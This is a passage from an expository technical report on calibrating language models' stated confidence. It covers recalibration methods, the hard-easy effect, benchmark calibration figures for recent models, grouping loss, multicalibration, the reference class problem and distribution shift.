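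With only nine successes, that AUROC has a standard error of about 0.10, and the evidence is weaker still because some successes shared a method of proof. The top bin holds one failed conjecture, so it provides almost no evidence about scores of 0.90. The overconfidence is far too large to be chance. Part of it may come from selection, since the model chose problems it thought it could solve, and any such list will favor problems whose difficulty the model underestimated. The probabilities were forecasts of the model's own success, so they don't show how well it would judge the truth of a factual claim.

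### Correcting scores after the fact

If a procedure's scores are systematically wrong, someone can learn a correction from enough scored claims with known answers and apply it to new scores. Three correction methods are common, and two of them work on log-odds. The log-odds of a score s is ln(s/(1 − s)), which is 0 at s = 0.50, positive above it and negative below it. The function σ converts log-odds back to a probability.

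Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a positive number T:

s′ = σ(log-odds(s) / T).

With T = 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and a score of 0.80 becomes 0.67, while 0.50 stays the same. T is called the temperature, after the sampling setting that rescales token probabilities in the same way. Here, though, the answer stays fixed and only its score changes.

Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999 for another kind of classifier, adds a shift:

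s′ = σ(a × log-odds(s) + b).

In both methods, software picks the values of T, or of a and b, that make the known outcomes in the calibration set most probable.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never get a lower corrected probability. It finds the corrected values that meet this condition and are closest to the outcomes in squared error. Suppose 100 claims score 0.60 and 70 are true, while another 100 score 0.70 and only 60 are true. The higher-scoring group has the lower observed rate, so the method merges the two groups and gives both 0.65. This flexibility helps when the errors follow an irregular pattern, but it requires more data, because with few claims the method will fit chance variation.

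The conjectures show why the choice of method matters. Every stated probability was at least 0.50, and temperature scaling can't move a score across 0.50, so it couldn't have brought the average near the 10.3% success rate. Platt scaling could match that rate by lowering all the log-odds by about 2.8, which would turn 0.525 into roughly 0.06 and 0.825 into roughly 0.22. But that shift is calculated from the same 87 outcomes used to judge it, so a fair test would need new conjectures.

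All three corrections are monotone, so they never reverse the order of two scores. Temperature scaling leaves AUROC unchanged, as does Platt scaling when a is positive. Isotonic regression can change it slightly by creating ties. None of them can separate claims that started with the same score. For the 1,000 trivia claims, the best possible correction changes 0.80 to 0.79 and lowers the Brier score from 0.1660 to 0.1659, but the false claims remain as hard to find. A correction also cannot make a score stable. If 1911 scores 0.95 under one wording and 0.50 under another, the corrected scores will generally still differ.

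A developer with a few hundred labelled claims can often correct a score that ranks claims well but gives the wrong probabilities. Rescaling cannot make a score rank claims well if it doesn't already, which is a reason to disagree with Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense when they call AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration. The correction also holds only for questions like those in the calibration set.

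### Hard questions and easy questions

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) is a preregistered study of stated confidence in 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Meta. The most capable included o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The six question sets covered true-or-false trivia, school science, logic problems from a law school admission test, reading comprehension, judgements of whether a supplied answer was true, and predictions of how long people would live. For multiple-choice questions, models gave each option a probability, and the highest was the confidence score.

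On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their favored answers and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on the logic problems, where average accuracy was 58.6%, and when judging whether supplied answers were true, as 52% were. But on science and reading comprehension, where they did well, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. It appears whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. If accuracy falls from 95% to 55% between two sets of questions while confidence falls only from 90% to 75%, the person or model is underconfident on the first set and overconfident on the second. An overall figure such as nine points of overconfidence therefore depends on how many of the questions were hard.

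Cleaning the data may also have affected the results by removing cases in which models were unsure. Michael and colleagues kept only questions to which every model gave a usable response, which reduced the logic set from 230 questions to 86. They also dropped 54 responses, such as "maybe", that expressed doubt but didn't fit the required format.

To vary difficulty without changing the type of question, they built LifeEval. A model learns a person's sex and the age that the person has already reached, and guesses the age at death. It also states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the true age. The actual probability comes from US government life tables. For a guess k and a margin r, it is

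p = Σ S_i × q_i, summed over ages i from k − r to k + r,

where S_i is the probability of surviving to age i, given the age already reached, and q_i is the probability that someone who reaches age i dies at that age.

LifeEval avoids the problem with single outcomes by comparing each stated probability with a probability from a life table, instead of with a 0 or a 1. If a model states 0.34 and the table gives 0.10, the model's estimate is 0.24 too high, and no one has to collect hundreds of similar cases to find that out. The library claim can't be checked this way because it has no such table.

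When guesses had to be within one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, but their accuracy was 9.6%. When guesses had to be within 20 years, average stated confidence was 80.5% and accuracy was 92.0%. Accuracy rose by 82 percentage points between the hardest and easiest questions, but stated confidence rose by only 46.

These averages combine two groups of models that differ widely in calibration. The five marketed as reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037 on LifeEval and a correlation of 0.94 between stated and actual probability. The other six had an average ECE of 0.150 and a correlation of 0.48. The two groups' guesses were almost equally good, with an average chance of being right of 54.2% for the reasoning models and 52.8% for the others. The best possible guesses would have averaged 56.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an ECE of 0.025, while Claude Haiku 3 had an ECE of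 0.267 because it stated an average probability of 79.8% for guesses with a 53.0% chance of being right.

Reasoning models also gave finer-grained probabilities. About 61% were multiples of five percentage points, compared with 91% for the other models. LifeEval is an unusual test, though, because a model can do well by working through known mortality statistics, and that method doesn't help it judge whether it has correctly recalled a library's opening date.

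### Published figures for recent models

Companies rarely publish calibration figures for their own models. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 included them, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They describe their review as illustrative, so they may have missed some cases. They also point out that most benchmarks already grade each answer as right or wrong, so a developer would only need to record a confidence score beside each grade.

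Outside tests fill part of the gap. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from experts in many subjects. Scale AI, a data company that maintains a leaderboard for it, asks models for their confidence and reports a root-mean-square calibration error. This is the square root of the average squared difference between confidence and accuracy across bins, so it gives large differences more weight than ECE does. An encyclopedia article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, reproduces the company's figures of February 18, 2026. The last column of the table adds the error a model with the same accuracy would have if it always stated 100% confidence.

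| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 68% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 76% |

All four models were badly overconfident. The first three had similar calibration errors, but Gemini was more confident than GPT-5 Pro. Gemini's error was close to what it would have been if it had always stated 100% confidence. GPT-5 Pro's error was far below the error it would have had at 100% confidence, and its average stated confidence can't have been above about 81%, because average overconfidence can't exceed the root-mean-square error. Gemini's calibration error was still about the same as GPT-5 Pro's, mainly because Gemini got more questions right.

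Newer models do better on the exam. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs benchmarks, reports an accuracy of 55.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 54.9% for Claude Opus 5. A model with that accuracy would have a calibration error of about 45% even if it stated 100% confidence in every answer, so a future drop to that level would not show that stated confidence had become more informative. Mistakes in the answer key can also make models look overconfident, because confident correct answers are marked wrong. The research organization FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

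ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some were ordinary problems in mathematics or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for a fact that a model could hardly know, such as the color of a street kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Within the GPT-5 family, the standard and high settings for reasoning effort gave 0.117 and 0.121, and the low setting gave 0.141.

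Five of the 15 models had Brier scores higher (worse) than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues interpret this as poor calibration, but the comparison is misleading because base uncertainty varies with accuracy. A model that got half the questions right and always stated 50% would be perfectly calibrated, yet its Brier score would be 0.25.

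Murphy's formula gives a fairer comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right, so its base uncertainty was 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143, and its confidence scores improved on that by 0.040. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got 70.5% right and had a Brier score of 0.105. The volunteer's base uncertainty was 0.208, so the improvement was 0.103. Although the two Brier scores are almost equal, the volunteer's confidence did much more to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. (This was one person on one set of questions, so it says little about people in general.)

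A model's stated confidence can be more accurate at some levels than at others. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports an average calibration error of 0.12 for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5 when the models filled gaps in proofs. At the highest level of confidence, however, the error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.12 for Gemini 3.1 and 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.5. A user who accepted only the most confident answers could have relied on GPT-5.2's much more than on Gemini 3.1's, even though the two models had the same average error.

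Sánchez (2026) reports a similar contrast for newer models in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*. On a quiz about reading charts, GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 97.9% and was right 97.1% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated almost the same confidence, 97.8%, but was right only 84.3% of the time. Claude Fable 5 matched GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy but stated an average confidence of only 89.3%. These figures need replication, because the quiz had only 34 underlying questions, each in three versions, and Sánchez works alone at a company that builds such tests.

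No comparable figures have been found for the flagship models released in September 2026. The newest results therefore cover models about a generation behind, and the tests differ too much to show a trend.

### Long answers and a model's own errors

Müller and colleagues found that agreement among samples was the best calibrated of four methods on long science answers. They collected 685,000 responses from open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on seven sets of science and mathematics questions, with ten samples for each prompt. P(True) was close to 1 for most answers from several models and had no meaningful relation to correctness.

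The fourth method, claim-conditioned probability, failed because it gave long answers scores near zero whether they were right or wrong. For each word, it computes what share of the likely alternatives' probability goes to words that preserve the meaning, then multiplies these shares across the whole answer. Even if every share were 0.99, the product over 500 words would be below 0.01. The answers in these tests were long because the model wrote out its reasoning before giving a short answer that software could check. The results therefore don't establish that agreement would be as well calibrated for the separate claims in an essay or a biography.

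A score that predicts errors well may reflect only how hard a question looks, not the particular model's strengths. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested this with 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six benchmarks. They asked each model whether it could answer a question, yes or no, and compared its replies with its performance. They use "calibration" to mean ranking, so their results measure discrimination and don't include ECE.

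Moran and Whiting's main test compares models in pairs. Suppose Claude says it can answer a question and Gemini says it can't. If the replies reflect knowledge of each model's own abilities, Claude should do better than Gemini on such questions. They measured the relation between replies and performance with Kendall's τ, where 0 means no relation. The average was 0.037 on general knowledge questions and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics problems. These small values came mostly from pairs in which one model was more accurate overall. Among models of similar accuracy, the relation disappeared on five of the six benchmarks.

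The exception was a set of competition mathematics problems, with an average of 0.072. The relation there appeared mostly in pairs of a reasoning model and another kind of model. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it first and then reported how that went. Moran and Whiting do not count this as metacognition, because the model is using its ability instead of estimating it. A user who only wants a good score has no reason to exclude it, and it may partly explain why reasoning models did so well on LifeEval.

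Other models' answers often predicted a model's performance better than its own answers did. Moran and Whiting asked selected models the same yes-or-no question 20 times and used the share of yes replies as a score. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, this score had an AUROC of 0.622, compared with 0.750 for the average of one reply from every model. For GPT-4o on competition mathematics, the figures were 0.630 and 0.742. Some of the advantage probably comes from averaging over many models, which cancels out their individual quirks.

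A yes-or-no reply can also hide differences in confidence, since a model that would have stated 55% and one that would have stated 95% both say yes. Because the models judged questions before answering them, the study leaves open whether a score given to a finished answer, such as 1911, is more informative about that model's own errors.

Confidence that reflects only the difficulty models share can still be calibrated, as the simulated predictor based on difficulty was. But it can't help a user decide which of two equally accurate models to ask.

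## How good overall calibration can hide errors in particular kinds of claim

Suppose that half of the 1,000 trivia claims scored 0.80 are about widely documented facts, such as the capital of a large country, and the other half are about obscure ones, such as the year a minor opera premiered. Of the 500 claims about documented facts, 465 are true (93%), and of the 500 about obscure facts, 325 are true (65%). The total is still 790, so the point on the reliability diagram lies almost on the diagonal, even though the score is 0.13 too low for the claims about documented facts and 0.15 too high for those about obscure ones.

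A user who checks every claim scored below 0.75 would check none of these. If the 500 obscure claims were scored 0.65 and the rest 0.93, the user would check only the obscure ones, which contain 175 of the 210 errors.

### Grouping loss

With the common score of 0.80, the Brier score is 0.166. With separate scores of 0.93 and 0.65, it would be (0.93 × 0.07 + 0.65 × 0.35)/2, or about 0.146. Nearly all of the difference is grouping loss, the loss from giving the same score to claims with different probabilities of being true.

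Let s be a claim's score, c the share true among all claims with that score, and q the share true among claims of the same kind with that score. Then

E[(s − y)²] = E[(s − c)²] + E[(c − q)²] + E[(q − y)²].

The three terms are the calibration loss, the grouping loss and the irreducible loss. For the 1,000 claims they are

0.0001 + 0.0196 + 0.1463 = 0.1660.

An ordinary calibration check measures only the calibration loss, which is tiny here. The grouping loss is the additional resolution, in the sense of Murphy's formula, that better scores could have had. Dividing the claims more finely can raise the grouping loss but never lower it, so an estimate based on particular groups is a lower bound. If each claim is its own kind, q is always 0 or 1 and the irreducible loss is zero.

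*Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2024) looked for this loss in language models, using facts from YAGO, a public database. There were roughly 10,000 facts each on birth dates, founders of businesses and composers of music. On birth dates, confidence scores based on agreement among Mistral-7B's sampled answers gave an overall calibration curve close to the diagonal. But calibration was satisfactory for American and French people and very poor for Indian and Chinese people. It was also worse for people whom few other Wikipedia pages link to.

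Ordinary recalibration doesn't remove errors specific to particular kinds of claim. For LLaMA-7B's answers about composers, isotonic regression lowered the Brier score by 42% but nearly doubled the estimated grouping loss. This can happen because isotonic regression merges scores, so more claims of different kinds get the same score.

Chen and colleagues then used a decision tree to sort the questions into eight groups by the model's internal representation of each question. They fitted a separate isotonic regression in each group. For the composers, this removed about nine-tenths of the remaining grouping loss and lowered the Brier score by a further 20%.

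The gain was far smaller for Mistral-7B's birth dates, where separate corrections improved the Brier score by only 0.4% over ordinary recalibration. An average over all claims gives little weight to a small group, so it may barely change even if that group's scores are very poor. Separate corrections had no advantage on two sets of open-ended questions. All the models in the study are several generations old, so its figures are weak evidence of how large the problem is today.

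### Calibration within every group on a list

Subgroup calibration requires scores to match frequencies within each named kind of claim. A group is a yes/no function g of a question and its answer, with g = 1 if the pair belongs to the group and g = 0 if it doesn't. Scores are calibrated on the group if

P(y = 1 | s, g = 1) = s at every level of s.

Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated, within a small tolerance, for every group on a list, including overlapping groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues applied it to language models in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024). They point out that a model that is calibrated overall could still be overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about the capitals of US states.

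Most language-model prompts come without group labels. Detommaso and colleagues grouped them by clustering similar ones, or by asking a language model yes/no questions such as whether a prompt involves mathematics.

The basic correction algorithm first rounds all the scores to a fixed grid. For every combination of group and score level, it finds the gap between the score and the share of claims that are true. It squares this gap and multiplies the result by the fraction of all claims in that combination. It then picks the combination with the largest result, changes its scores to the share of its claims that are true, and repeats the search. It stops when the error in every group is small enough. Apart from rounding, each correction lowers the Brier score on the data used to fit it, so the process has to end.

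In the trivia example, suppose the list of groups is "all claims", "obscure" and "dates". Dates make up half of the obscure claims and half of the documented claims. Among the obscure claims, 60% of the dates and 70% of the rest are true. Among the documented claims, 92% of the dates and 94% of the rest are true. The algorithm then makes these corrections.

| Step | Claims corrected | Old score | New score | Brier score afterwards |
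|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 obscure claims | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.155 |
| 2 | 500 documented claims | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.146 |
| 3 | 250 obscure dates | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.146 |
| 4 | 250 other obscure claims | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.145 |

After the second step, 0.65 is right on average for obscure claims, but only because it is too high for dates and too low for the rest. Lowering the dates to 0.60 reveals that the probability for the other claims is too low, and the algorithm then raises it. Because the groups overlap, correcting each one once isn't enough.

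Each correction needs enough claims with known answers in the relevant group and at the relevant score. The correction for obscure dates uses 250 such claims, which gives a standard error of about 0.03, so a gap of 0.05 could well be due to chance. With only 25 claims, the standard error would be about 0.10, and the correction could easily make the scores worse.

Detommaso and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested four models on six sets of questions. On all six, the basic algorithm had a higher (worse) average Brier score than a simple correction that ignored groups. They then changed the algorithm to correct larger sets of claims at a time, and to stop when a set was too small or when the Brier score on separate data stopped falling.

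The revised algorithm beat the best correction without groups on four of the six sets, but never by more than 0.004. The effect within a single subject could be larger. For questions about security, the average squared gap between score and accuracy was 0.149 before correction. Rescaling without groups lowered it to 0.038 and the revised algorithm lowered it to 0.024, so most of the improvement came from ordinary recalibration.

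### Groups based on a model's reasoning

Errors can also cancel within a topic. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) gives an example from 87 answers about computer security by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. After a correction by topic, these answers had scores between 0.70 and 0.80. Their average score was 0.761 and 74.7% were right, which looks like good calibration.

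The model wrote out its reasoning before answering. In 34 cases, it considered more than one plausible answer in that reasoning, and only half of its final answers were right. In the other 53 cases, 90.6% were right. The average score was about 0.76 in both groups. A difference in accuracy this large would be unlikely to arise by chance between two groups chosen beforehand, but the researchers picked this example to illustrate the problem.

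Fedorova and colleagues used such differences to define groups. They wrote yes/no questions about the reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or revises an earlier claim, and had a language model answer them. They then ran the multicalibration algorithm with topic groups, with reasoning groups and with both. The table gives Brier scores on questions they had not used for the corrections.

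| Question set | No groups | Topic groups | Reasoning groups | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.137 | 0.127 | 0.113 | 0.112 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 0.184 | 0.163 | 0.141 | 0.139 |
| TriviaQA | 0.209 | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.163 |
| PopQA | 0.148 | 0.114 | 0.125 | 0.109 |

On three of the four sets, reasoning groups helped more than topic groups, and adding topics to them barely improved the results. Fedorova and colleagues take this to mean that errors in the scores depend on how the model reasoned rather than on what it was asked. On PopQA, the fourth set, topic groups helped more, which doesn't fit that explanation. This may be because a model's reasoning shows few signs of uncertainty when it recalls a wrong fact about an obscure subject.

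The method needs only a consistent relation between features of the written reasoning and errors in the scores, so it can work even if the reasoning isn't a faithful record of how the model reached its answer. The main results come from one model with 8 billion parameters, so other models may need different questions about their reasoning.

Fedorova and colleagues prove that adding a group can lower the Brier score only if it reveals errors that the existing groups miss. Even then, the score may not improve.

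### Finding regions without naming them first

A list of groups can detect only the errors that someone thought to look for. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, instead estimate the error at every point in the space of possible questions. Their miscalibration field is

δ(x) = E[y − s | x],

where x is the input to the model. It is negative where the model is overconfident and positive where it is underconfident. In the trivia example with only two kinds of claim, δ would be −0.15 for obscure claims and +0.13 for documented ones.

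A single outcome is too noisy to estimate δ for one question, so the method averages over similar questions. A small neural network maps the language model's internal activity on each question to a point in an abstract space. The method then estimates δ for a new question by averaging y − s over questions with known answers, giving nearer questions more weight.

The averages depend on which questions the network places near each other. If overconfident and underconfident answers are close together, their errors cancel and the averages are near zero. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore train the network to make the squares of the averages as large as possible, which separates the two kinds of answer. The network could also make the squares large by isolating every question, but each average would then just reproduce the noise in a single outcome, so the training also penalizes questions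 with too few neighbors.

In a simulation with three hidden clusters, the overall reliability diagram looked good even though only one cluster was calibrated. Of the other two, one was overconfident and one was underconfident. The estimated field had a correlation of 0.95 with the true field.

They then tested 12 language models (their appendix names only ten) on four datasets, giving 48 model-dataset pairs. Three datasets contained multiple-choice questions, two on many subjects and one on medicine. For the fourth, the models had to say which of two responses a person had preferred. For each pair, the researchers marked the regions where the estimated field was below −0.05 or above 0.05. They measured calibration error in each region on separate test questions, using a version of ECE that replaces bins with smooth averages.

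In 18 of the 48 pairs, the calibration error in the worse region exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06. That region held an average of 41% of the test questions in those pairs, so the overall figure understated the error for a large share of the test set.

Some of the gap can come from the search itself, because the method looks for regions with large errors. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar checked six pairs by shuffling the correct answers in the training data, which destroys any real pattern, and rerunning the search. For Qwen3-8B on the preference data, the gap was 0.135 with the real answers and averaged 0.063 with shuffled ones. For a small Llama model on general exam questions, the figures were 0.124 and 0.025. The real gap was larger in all six pairs, but in the Qwen case nearly half of it could appear without any hidden pattern.

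Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used only base models because their scores cover more of the range from 0 to 1, which makes regional differences easier to see. The 41% figure may not hold for the instruction-tuned models that most people use. Also, the preference data measures agreement with a person's choice rather than truth.

The estimated field can also be used to correct scores locally. This correction reduced calibration error in both overconfident and underconfident regions, while temperature scaling and isotonic regression often increased it where scores were already well calibrated. The method doesn't show why a region is miscalibrated or label it in terms a user would recognize. A named group such as "obscure dates" is easier to act on, but someone has to think to include it.

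### Rare facts and the answers a model chooses to give

Overall calibration can be misleading about the subset of answers that a model chooses to give. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt that told the model it would score 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". The prompt also asked the model to state its confidence and gave it principles such as making no assumptions without evidence. After each "I don't know", they asked the model for its best guess, to compare the withheld answers with those it had chosen to give.

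On PopQA, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions without being pressed, and 64.5% of those answers were right. The other results imply that only about 20% of its withheld guesses were right. Its ECE was 0.104 over all the questions but 0.147 over the answers it chose to give, which are the only ones a user would normally see. Llama 3 8B was also worse calibrated on the answers it gave, with an ECE of 0.497 compared with 0.446 overall. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was better calibrated on the answers it gave, with an ECE of 0.308 compared with 0.332 overall.

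Zong and colleagues also compared questions about the most popular and least popular thirds of subjects. In both groups, the full prompt reduced the share of given answers that were wrong, but the reduction was larger for the least popular subjects. A single average would understate the benefit for questions about obscure subjects and overstate it for questions about famous ones.

### One claim in many reference classes

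A trivia claim about the year of a minor opera's premiere belongs to several groups. Among claims originally scored 0.80, 79% are true overall, compared with 76% of claims about dates, 65% of obscure claims and 60% of obscure claims about dates. All four frequencies are correct, and each could serve as the probability of this claim. Choosing between them is the reference class problem, which the logician John Venn discussed in the nineteenth century.

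The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That favors 60% here, but a still narrower class, such as obscure opera premieres, might contain only six claims. The narrowest possible class contains just this claim, and its frequency is 0 or 1. The rule also doesn't settle which class to use when two overlap and neither contains the other. If 85% of claims about music were true, we would have to choose between that figure and the 65% for obscure claims, unless we had enough obscure claims about music to measure how often they are true.

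Multicalibration resolves some of these conflicts. The algorithm's score of 0.60 for obscure dates is compatible with 76% of all dates being true, because 76% is the average of 60% for obscure dates and 92% for documented ones. But it resolves conflicts only for groups on the list, so if music isn't listed, the scores can still be wrong for music.

The philosopher Lily Hu argues in *Does Calibration Mean What They Say It Means* (2025) that calibration within groups doesn't determine what a score means for an individual. She discusses the fairness of scores that predict people's behavior, such as a defendant's risk of being arrested again. Defenders of calibration often say that if scores are calibrated within each racial group, a given score means the same thing whatever a person's race.

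Hu objects that each person also belongs to many other groups. A score can be calibrated for a racial group as a whole and still be too high for the young women in it. Anyone who interprets a person's score using one group's frequency assumes, without argument, that this group is the right reference class. That interpretation would be justified only if the score were calibrated within every group the person belongs to, which would require a perfect predictor.

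Fedorova and colleagues note that if every possible case had its own group, an exactly multicalibrated predictor would have to give each case its true conditional probability. Detommaso and colleagues add that the probability of a single case may not be coherent, because the answer may already be determined. No finite set of labelled claims could establish such probabilities for every possible question.

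*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2023) offered a reply to this kind of skepticism before Hu's paper appeared. Aaron Roth, one of Detommaso's co-authors, wrote it with Alexander Tolbert and Scott Weinstein. They argue that two people with access to the same data need not accept large disagreements about individual probabilities, because they can collect the cases where their forecasts differ and compare both forecasts with the outcomes.

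Suppose one forecaster sorts the 1,000 trivia claims by obscurity and gives a probability of 0.65 to obscure claims and 0.93 to documented ones. Another sorts them by type and gives 0.76 to dates and 0.82 to everything else. Both are perfectly calibrated on these claims, but their forecasts differ by at least 0.11 for every claim.

The second forecaster gives all 500 obscure claims higher probabilities than the first does. These probabilities average 0.79, but only 65% of the claims are true, so they are 0.14 too high on average. The second forecaster's probabilities for documented claims are 0.14 too low on average. If we lower the probabilities for obscure claims by 0.14 and raise those for documented claims by the same amount, the second forecaster gives obscure dates 0.62, other obscure claims 0.68, documented dates 0.90 and other documented claims 0.96. The two forecasters then differ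 by only 0.03 on every claim.

Whenever two sets of forecasts differ substantially on enough cases, the outcomes will show that at least one set is wrong on those cases. Correcting that set lowers its squared error, so the corrections must eventually stop, leaving forecasts that nearly agree on almost all cases.

Two forecasters can nearly agree and both be wrong about particular claims. If both had sorted claims by obscurity alone, they would have agreed on 0.65 for obscure dates, and comparing their forecasts would not have shown that only 60% were true. Comparing forecasts also can't settle a disagreement over a handful of claims, because there would be too few outcomes to tell who was wrong.

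Another reply is to treat a claim's probability as a prediction from stated information, and to give up the idea that the claim has one true probability between 0 and 1. The prediction is 0.65 given that the claim is obscure, and 0.60 given that it is obscure and concerns a date. The second prediction is better if using the extra information gives a lower Brier score on new claims of the same kind. Hu's objection still holds against anyone who reports 0.65 as the probability of the claim without naming the group of claims it was calculated from.

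## Whether a calibration result applies to the question at hand

The trivia check included obscure opera premieres but nothing much like the library's opening date. Dividing the trivia claims into smaller groups can't make up for that. To rely on the check, the user needs domain validity, P_A(y = 1 | s) ≈ P_B(y = 1 | s), where A is the population of trivia questions and B is that of questions like the one about the library.

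The user also has to choose B, which is the reference class problem again. "Opening dates of small-town libraries" and "local history" are both reasonable choices. A practical one is the set of questions the user expects to ask, because the user can draw a sample from it.

### What can differ between the two sets

Any difference between A and B is a distribution shift. Some shifts, called covariate shifts, change only how common each kind of question is. Others, called concept shifts, change how often claims of the same kind with the same score are true.

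| What differs | Example | What usually changes |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Trivia to local history | The mix, if the calibration set includes the new topic; otherwise the old data can't show |
| Difficulty | Famous facts to obscure ones | The mix, if the calibration set includes both |
| Share of true claims | 77% true to 50% true | The mix of true and false claims |
| Question format | Four options to a free answer | The link, since a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time |
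| Language | English to Welsh | The link, since a model may give the right answer in only one of them |
| Date | Events before the model's training to events after it | The link |
| Access to tools | No web search to web search | The link |
| Model version | An old model to its replacement | The link |
| Source of the score | Counting samples to asking for a number | The link |

These are rules of thumb. For example, if the calibration set already contains many Welsh questions, switching to Welsh only changes the proportion of questions in each language.

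Even a setting that seems minor, such as sampling temperature, can change a calibration result. When Yang and colleagues lowered the temperature of gpt-oss-20b from 1.0 to 0.25, its average accuracy on TriviaQA hardly changed (65.1% and 65.7%), but the capability loss of its stated confidence rose from 0.120 to 0.186. Part of the increase occurs because a model repeats itself more at low temperature, so its success rate on each question moves towards 0 or 1 and becomes harder to match. The loss from random scores also rose, but only from 0.264 to 0.289. Yang and colleagues conclude that their evaluations are stable across temperatures, which is fair for the ranking of the methods but less so for the capability loss of stated confidence.

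### What reweighting can repair

Of the trivia claims scored 0.80, 65% of the obscure half and 93% of the documented half were true. Suppose nine-tenths of a user's questions are obscure. If both rates stay the same, the share of true claims at 0.80 will be

0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.93 ≈ 0.68.

The score of 0.80 is now too high, although neither kind of claim has become less accurate.

Reweighting the old data gives this answer. Each obscure claim counts 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times and each documented claim 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times. In general, the weight of a question x is P_B(x)/P_A(x), the frequency of such questions in the target population divided by their frequency in the calibration set.

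Uneven weights make the estimate less precise. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each claim's weight. Here it is about 610, so the 1,000 weighted claims give about as much precision as 610 equally weighted ones. If the calibration set had contained only ten obscure claims, nearly the whole estimate would have depended on those ten, and if it had contained none, there would have been no obscure claims to reweight.

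A change in the share of true claims needs a different correction. Of the 2,000 claims in the trivia check, 77.4% were true, or odds of 3.42 to 1. At a score of 0.80, the odds were 0.79/0.21, or 3.76 to 1. Suppose only half of the local-history claims are true, but the spread of scores within each group, true and false, stays the same, which statisticians call label shift. Then the odds at 0.80 fall to 3.76/3.42 = 1.10 to 1, a probability of 0.52.

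Under that assumption, the user can estimate the share of true claims without checking any. In the trivia set, 91% of true claims and 62% of false ones scored at least 0.80. If 76% of the local-history claims score that high, about half of them would be true. But the assumption may well be wrong. A model that had learned many wrong opening years, and repeated them consistently, would give its false claims higher scores on local history than on trivia.

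Neither correction works when the link has changed. Suppose the user switches to a new model, and only 50% of its obscure claims scored 0.80 are true. If the rate for documented claims is unchanged, the share of claims scored 0.80 that are true is now 0.54 in the population that is nine-tenths obscure. The reweighted estimate is still 0.68, because it still relies on the old model's results and reweighting only changes how much each one counts.

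### Confidence trained on mathematics

Transfer experiments show how large the problem is. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained two Cohere models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. The models learned to state one confidence before reasoning and another after answering. The reward for the first depended on how close it was to the model's success rate over several attempts at the problem, and the reward for the second on how close it was to 1 if that answer was right or 0 if it was wrong.

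They then tested the second number on new mathematics problems and on three sets of other questions, with no further training.

| Test set | Accuracy, 7B | ECE, 7B | Accuracy, 30B | ECE, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 78.0% | 0.028 | 81.7% | 0.022 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 38.2% | 0.093 | 58.0% | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 63.0% | 0.082 | 57.0% | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 5.0% | 0.296 | 4.9% | 0.399 |

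The mathematics results look slightly better than they should, because Finlay and colleagues used the same test questions to choose which stage of training to report. This bias can't explain why the ECE is ten times as large on SimpleQA.

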